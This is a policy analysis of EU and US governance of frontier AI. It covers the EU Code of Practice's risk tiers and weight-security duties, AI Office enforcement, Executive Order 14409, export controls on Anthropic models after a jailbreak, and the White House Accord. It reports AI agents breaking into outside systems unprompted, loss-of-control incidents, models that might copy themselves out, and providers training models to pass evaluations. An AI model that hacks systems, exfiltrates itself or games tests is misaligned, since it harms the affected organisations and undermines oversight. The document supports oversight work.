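The Framework's capability levels are called systemic risk tiers. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers, including at least one higher than the model has reached. If a model reaches the top tier, the company must add a higher one. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

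The Code leaves the content of the tiers to the company. For cyber offence, they might look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help experienced attackers work faster | Monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | Break into a small company's simulated network, without help, in at least 20% of attempts | Blocking of attack requests; full access only for vetted security researchers |
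| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems without help | No release until new safeguards exist |

The company must leave a safety margin because its tests may have underestimated the model's capabilities and its safeguards may fail. Suppose the model breaks into the small company's network in 14% of attempts. If true rates have turned out to be up to 1.5 times what the company's earlier tests measured, the true rate here could be as high as 14% × 1.5 = 21%, which is above the tier 2 threshold. The company should then treat the model as tier 2 and apply the corresponding safeguards.

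The company must decide whether each individual risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable, using all the evidence, including how well the safeguards work. It may find a risk acceptable even if the model has reached a tier. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

If a company finds that a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it must hold back the model or restrict access to it, as necessary. It may have to withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. The company must then add safeguards and repeat the identification, analysis and decision before going any further. The Code sets no limit on the number of attempts, but a company whose safeguards never become good enough must keep the model off the market.

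Although the rule covers both development and release, the Code is much more specific about release. It lists ways to restrict or withdraw a model but does not state when a company must interrupt a training run.

### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The Code lists possible safety mitigations and lets the company choose among them. For example, the company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter its inputs and outputs. The mitigations it chooses must withstand people's attempts to get around them.

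Cyber offence is a difficult case because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A security engineer must find a flaw before repairing it. Staged access is useful here because the company can give the full model to vetted security teams and a more restricted version to everyone else, then widen access as it learns how people use the model.

Such safeguards are of little use if someone steals the model's weights and runs them without filters, so the company must also set a Security Goal stating which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include criminal groups and insiders. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attackers as equivalent to ten experienced professionals who already have major attack infrastructure and spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the operation. Their description does not mention state intelligence services, which have far more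 resources. A company has to plan for those services only if it expects them to attack, but the developer of a highly capable cyber model would struggle to argue that no state would be interested.

The company has to protect its model weights from insiders, who can be people or AI models. It must check the backgrounds of employees who could get access to the weights, and run its models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. It must also keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them and limit who can access them. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

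The security duties end once the company makes the weights public or securely deletes them. They don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### What the AI Office receives

Before release, the company must explain in a Safety and Security Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used and what could make this conclusion wrong. For cyber offence, for example, it would provide all relevant test results and describe how testers obtained them. It must also compare the risk that remains with its safeguards in place to what the model can do when testers bring out its full abilities.

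The company's report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which helps the AI Office check the company's summary of the tests. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so, which gives the AI Office some advance notice of changes.

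The company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report explaining why it decided to proceed, and the full version up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval, so the AI Office may first see the full evidence about a model three weeks after the public has begun using it. A company that never releases a model doesn't have to write a Model Report on it.

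The public gets less information. A company publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercial secrets and details that would help attackers.

### After release

Attackers may find uses for the model that nobody tested, so the company must keep monitoring it. For cyber offence, it could check hacker forums and newly discovered malware for signs that attackers have used the model. At a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce in July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies can use real-world usage data in this monitoring, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

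The company must update its Model Report when it has reason to doubt its original conclusion. This could happen after an incident or near miss, after someone publishes a better test, or when the model gains new tools or more computing time per task. If the company makes a change that undermines the conclusion, it must complete a new assessment before releasing that change. For example, if it wants to let the programming model operate a computer by itself, it can't rely on the old cyber tests, because the model may now be able to carry out an attack that it could previously only describe.

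For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, even without such an event. It can skip this update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 separates the people who build a model from those who check its risks. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their own work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and must not also be responsible for research or products. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process, and an internal auditor or someone similar tells that body whether the process is adequate. A company that uses this structure appropriately is presumed to meet the measure, but it can organise itself differently.

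The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) contains a detailed checklist for this part of the commitment, which it describes as the part most in need of clarification. Companies must also give the people assigned responsibility for risk enough money, staff, information and computing power. They undertake to promote a healthy "risk culture". The drafters suggest signs of such a culture, such as staff feeling comfortable raising concerns and no retaliation against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

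### Lighter rules for similar models and small firms

A company does not have to repeat all this work for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Suppose it follows the programming model with a smaller, cheaper version. It can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for cyber offence under three conditions:

1. The company can't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could contribute to a cyberattack.
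2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The older model must also qualify as a "safe reference model". Usually this means that it has completed the full process, the company found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that skipped parts of the process because it was itself "similarly safe" does not seem to qualify. This should prevent a company from avoiding full assessment by releasing a long series of slightly stronger models. Models that were on the market before the Code was published can serve as references without having completed the process, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to believe their risks are unacceptable.

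The company then does not need external evaluators for that risk. If the new model is similarly safe for every systemic risk, the company can also skip the routine six-monthly update. Each risk is assessed separately, so a model could be similarly safe for cyber offence but still need full tests for biological weapons. If the reference model later stops qualifying as one, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

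Small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly above that size, can write less detailed Model Reports if their limited capacity requires it. They can also make a single board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. They still have to define risk tiers and keep within them, which is sensible because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

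### Companies set their own limits

The Code sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Each company writes its own criteria, applies them to its own model and decides whether to proceed. In the example above, another company could set the limit for tier 2 at 60% instead of 20% and release an equally capable model with fewer safeguards. That company would also reach the market sooner, so a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious one.

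The chairs and vice-chairs do not answer this objection in their statement. They mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in general terms. One constraint is fairly clear. Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk, and a code that explains how to comply with it could not easily add one. The drafters also acknowledge in the recitals that experts are still learning how to make these models safe. A fixed limit chosen in 2025 might have been wrong or become outdated as tests improved.

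The company does have to justify its criteria to the AI Office, and the criteria must ensure that the risk is acceptable, which a 60% limit might not do. The weakness of this check is that the AI Office must argue case by case that criteria are inadequate, without a number or an agreed standard to cite.

One such argument has already begun over the "marginal-risk" clauses in some safety frameworks. These clauses allow a company to advance its own models when competitors have deployed potentially unsafe ones, on the reasoning that one more dangerous model adds little to the existing danger. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the limit for all of them. CADE reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante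 Modelle* adds that companies would have to meet strict requirements on evidence and procedure. The AI Office has therefore accepted that a competitor's behaviour can sometimes justify taking more risk, but it does not leave that judgement entirely to the company.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 in February 2026. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The others are WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Cohere, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. Some earlier signatories were no longer listed, including Accexible, which had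 still been on the Commission's list in April. The Commission's page gives no reason.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety chapter. If the chairs were right to expect only 5 to 15 providers with systemic-risk duties, many of the 21 signatories probably have no model to which it applies. More importantly, the list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work corresponds to the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

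xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said at the time that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far. It therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went beyond the scope of the AI Act. The second complaint is at least arguable, since Article 55 does not mention risk tiers or a chief risk officer, for instance, although a company can depart from the Code's model of internal responsibility. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

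Any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same Article 55 duties as a signatory. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects each provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

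## How is the EU enforcing its rules?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, demand changes and impose fines. It acts through the AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the rules for these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National regulators enforce much of the rest of the AI Act but have no power over model providers. The Commission would normally begin by requesting information and could eventually take a model off the market. So far it is publicly known only to have requested information.

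### Requests for information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission can do this without suspecting a breach, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, and again before demanding access to the model or requesting changes.

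In the example from the discussion of the Code, a programming model broke into a simulated company network in 14% of attempts. The AI Office could ask for the full test records, the tools the testers gave the model, and the reasons for the developer's safety margin. The answers might reveal careless testing, but the AI Office would still be relying on the developer's own evidence.

### Testing the model

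The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, but must first consult the AI Board, where member states are represented. *Article 92* in the European Commission's consolidated text allows an evaluation when the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance. It also allows one to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. The AI Office does not have to send questions before evaluating a model for systemic risks.

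The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have, and set minimum speeds. These rules are meant to stop a provider from frustrating an evaluation by offering a slow connection or a heavily filtered version of the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests, because a provider that could read the logs would learn which dangers the AI Office was looking for and could train the model to do well on the test questions.

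The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably unavoidable, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. The provider can object in writing to an expert's appointment, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

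### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel has 60 members and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) says at least a simple majority of members must support an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. That is a demanding requirement for a warning that may be urgent, although the panel can add more specific procedures.

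The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers but does not have to, according to *Article 90* in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its own work.

### Measures against a model

*Article 93* in the European Commission's consolidated text lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request where "necessary and appropriate":

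- The provider must comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the ordinary duties and the appointment of an EU representative.
- The provider must reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
- The provider must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 93 calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

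Oddly, the first kind of measure on the list does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If the AI Office thinks the programming model's safeguards are too weak, it has to evaluate the model before it can require better ones. The wording does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal, but in practice the Commission would struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary and appropriate if it had not tested the model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall also apply only to the market, so none of them would by itself stop a developer from running the model internally.

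A provider can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk voluntarily. If it offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or the systemic risk changes significantly.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission can then keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings, on the basis of a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101, which deals with fines, mentions interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power that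 the legislators did not grant.

### Fines and the right to reply

*Article 101* in the European Commission's consolidated text caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. For any company with a turnover below 500 million, the maximum is 15 million, which could exceed a small start-up's annual revenue. Every fine must be proportionate.

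The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

1. breaks the relevant rules of the Act
2. ignores a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
3. does not carry out a measure requested under Article 93
4. refuses access to a model for an evaluation

The first of these covers the safety duties in Article 55, so the Commission can fine a company for breaching them without first requesting a measure. When it sets the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but the sentence that grants the power to punish mentions only fines.

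*Article 94*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the provider the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Under that regulation, authorities must give reasons for their measures and, except in urgent cases, hear the company first. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file, but they can't share it with the provider. The provider can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine, though the Court can increase it as well as reduce or cancel it.

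The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, including a request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

### Who can alert the AI Office to a breach

The AI Office can monitor providers on its own initiative and check whether they follow a code of practice they have signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 89*. It has also opened three channels for outsiders and employees.

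| Channel | Who can use it | Accepts reports on model providers' duties (Articles 53 to 55) | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Anyone | No | No |
| Downstream complaints channel | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Yes | Yes |

The complaint channel open to the public does not cover frontier safety. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model, but expressly excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) does cover those duties, but complainants must explain why they qualify as downstream providers. If an AI agent hacked a hospital, the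 hospital could not use this channel to complain about the agent's developer unless the hospital itself offered an AI system built on a general-purpose model. It could still write to the AI Office, but it would not have the right to complain that Article 89 gives to downstream providers.

Employees are in a better position, and they are more likely to know about problems before release. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that they should receive an acknowledgement within seven working days and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. When the tool opened, the EU's legal protection against retaliation did not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act, but it was due to do so from 2 August 2026.

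### What the Commission has done so far

Before August, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to models voluntarily. In May 2026, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was proactively offering access, while talks with Anthropic had not yet reached that stage, according to KFGO. The Decoder described Anthropic as the more difficult of the two.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, later said that one group of requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and concerned safety, while the other went to about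 20 companies and concerned copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The figure of about ten is within the range of 5 to 15 that the Code's drafters expected.

Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on how external evaluations should work, because advances in the models were making them harder to assess.

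The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. Regnier called the letters "simple requests for information" and said that dialogue with all the companies was continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. A company can still be fined for ignoring such a request or answering it misleadingly. Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

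In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. The question about monitoring is relevant beyond these incidents, because a developer that can't follow what its model is doing is less likely to stop it in time.

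Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reports that the Commission is gathering information about incidents. It does not report that the Commission has opened a formal proceeding, evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a provider.

### Is the Commission too slow?

The argument about the pace of enforcement began before the powers took effect. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

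Commission officials, however, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents privately before the news became public, according to Euronext. If so, Benifei was wrong about how the Commission found out. But even by this account, the Commission depended on what the companies chose to tell it and could not yet compel them to tell it more.

In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that systemic risk changed drastically in 2026, because the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. They want the Commission to follow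 up its requests with its full range of powers, including evaluating models, removing them from the market and imposing fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their models, such as training compute and test results, and to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

The Commission has some good reasons to proceed step by step. Before it can test a model to assess compliance, it must find that the provider's information is insufficient, so it has to request information first. A fine based on weak evidence could also fail in court. Cooperation can produce information quickly, as the companies' private briefings in July did. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

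These reasons do not fully explain why the Commission has not gone further, at least in public. The Act allows it to evaluate a model with systemic risk without first finding that a provider's answers are insufficient, and the summer's incidents seem an obvious reason to do so. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, and that such statements might be part of the companies' marketing. An evaluation would be a good way to test whether the systems are as dangerous as the companies say. The November questions could still lead to one, particularly if the answers are incomplete.

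### Pressure from the United States

Many of the leading frontier developers are American, so strict enforcement will affect American companies heavily even if the AI Office treats everyone alike. American officials have objected to European technology rules for years. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised foreign governments for tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations that he said discriminated against American technology companies. Both objected to EU-style digital regulation in general, not to Article 55 in particular. Industry has made more specific complaints, such as Meta's argument that the Code of Practice goes beyond the AI Act.

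The August requests are harder to call discriminatory because they also went to European and Chinese companies. It is also unclear whether American pressure has slowed the AI Office. In the week before enforcement began, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros, according to Fortune (2026), so the Commission is evidently willing to risk a dispute to enforce its other digital laws. Ordering a leading American model off the European market would be a bigger step, and the Commission has not yet had to decide whether to take it.

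The EU is also trying to persuade the United States to agree to common rules. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU has so far failed to persuade Trump, but it renewed its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees cooperation with the new Congress as a possible, though slow, route to talks on worldwide rules.

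## What does the US federal government do without a statute?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the government asks frontier developers to cooperate and, when it wants to compel them, uses laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Its main instrument is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which invites developers to let the government test the hacking abilities of their most capable models before release. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, which raised the question of how voluntary the cooperation is.

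### From AI safety to AI security

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's Executive Order 14110, President Trump ordered officials to write an "AI Action Plan", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The plan was published that July. Most of it concerned data centres, deregulation and exports of American technology, but it also called on the government to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

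The Biden administration set up the centre that was to lead those tests as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not include other frontier developers and did not provide for informing the public about the tests.

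The priorities changed along with the name. Biden's order covered safety broadly, including whether models act in line with human values. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift since then towards security, meaning protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

For its first 16 months, the administration mostly tried to remove obstacles to AI development, including with a December 2025 order against state AI laws. Then Anthropic built Mythos, a model that can exploit security flaws at a pace experts called unprecedented. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners so they could secure critical software. Ropes & Gray describes the June order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

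### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after the White House called off a first signing on 21 May. The Federal Register published the official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 2, on cyber defence, directs agencies to strengthen the government's computer systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. These measures are meant to give defenders a head start, since a model that is good at finding flaws helps whoever gets it first.

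Section 3, which matters most to developers, gives agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

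The order doesn't use training compute to decide which models qualify, so a small model with exceptional hacking skills could still be covered. This avoids the main weakness of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The drawback is that the order's threshold is secret, so a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will exceed it.

The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

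Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The government could get access on 30 January, 30 days before the banks, but it might get less time because 30 days is the maximum. The order sets no minimum interval between the banks' access and public release, and it doesn't specify what happens if the tests go badly. The developer could add safeguards, postpone the release, or go ahead as planned.

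Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers they have under other laws.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Such break-ins are already crimes. The main offence of unauthorised access requires intent, so it applies more clearly to a criminal who sends an agent to hack a bank than to a developer whose agent does so unprompted. Ropes & Gray still advise companies that run autonomous agents to check whether their access controls reduce the risk of such a charge.

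### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration's AI framework was finished but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report summarised by the Croatian news site tportal (*Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*). Only developers and researchers who need the criteria for covered models will be able to see them.

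CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September, although OpenAI had submitted its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for testing. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark classified, because detailed test tasks could help attackers, and a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the framework's ordinary terms, such as how the government protects a company's secrets or chooses trusted partners. But an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

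The new arrangements have affected model testing in Britain. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British government's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, although the institute had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Because the institute routinely tests advanced models, a long American review could mean that fewer experts examine a model before its release.

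### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, the first version of Mythos for the general public. When users asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a different model answered. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected customers could use it.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland for Bloomberg, reported that the letter required the company to get permission before letting any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, use either one. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to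 be sure of complying.

The government said a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. The CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said that the letter did not explain the concern in detail and that officials had described only one limited technique, and only orally. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak. It added that the US government and other testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the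 launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would in effect stop all new frontier models.

It is hard to judge between these accounts because the government has not disclosed the risks it found, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing them down. Finding flaws to fix them is also ordinary defensive work, so a filter that blocked every such request would make the model much less useful to the people it is supposed to help.

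On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos to organisations that the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, a New York Times report by Frenkel and Swanson, describes Lutnick's letter to the company. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to inform it of malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

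According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Neither the Bloomberg nor the New York Times report names a statute, but the most likely one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for the Commerce Department's controls on commercial technology. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so an export rule could apply to employees in San Francisco.

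Ghaffary and Eastland note that the directive raised doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. Someone who uses a model through a website receives its answers but never its weights. The government would therefore have to argue that either the answers or the access itself counts as an export of controlled technology. No court appears to have ruled on this, and the department lifted the directive after 18 days.

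### How voluntary is the cooperation?

The suspension did not contradict the executive order, because the order's statement about licensing applies only to section 3. But it showed developers that the government had another way to stop a release. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration had approved. No known licensing rule applied to OpenAI, but its largest rival had just had to disable its best models for all customers. OpenAI complied, though it said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

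The government is also an important customer. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they failed to agree on how the military could use the company's models. The label could limit federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products, and the company has sued to challenge it. A developer that refuses a voluntary request must therefore consider its government contracts as well as possible export controls. Ropes & Gray predicted in June that the order's voluntary terms could become expectations as more companies joined, but the Anthropic case suggests that companies have stronger reasons than peer pressure to take part.

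This pressure makes leading developers less likely to refuse to have their models tested, but it also leaves a great deal to officials' discretion. Anthropic received a letter on a Friday evening and had to guess at the details. The European Commission can also order a dangerous model off the market, but the AI Act specifies the grounds, and the Commission must normally hear the provider first.

### The White House Accord

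On 29 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and an executive order of the same day directs agencies to use it. According to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch that day but did not sign.

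Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
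3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

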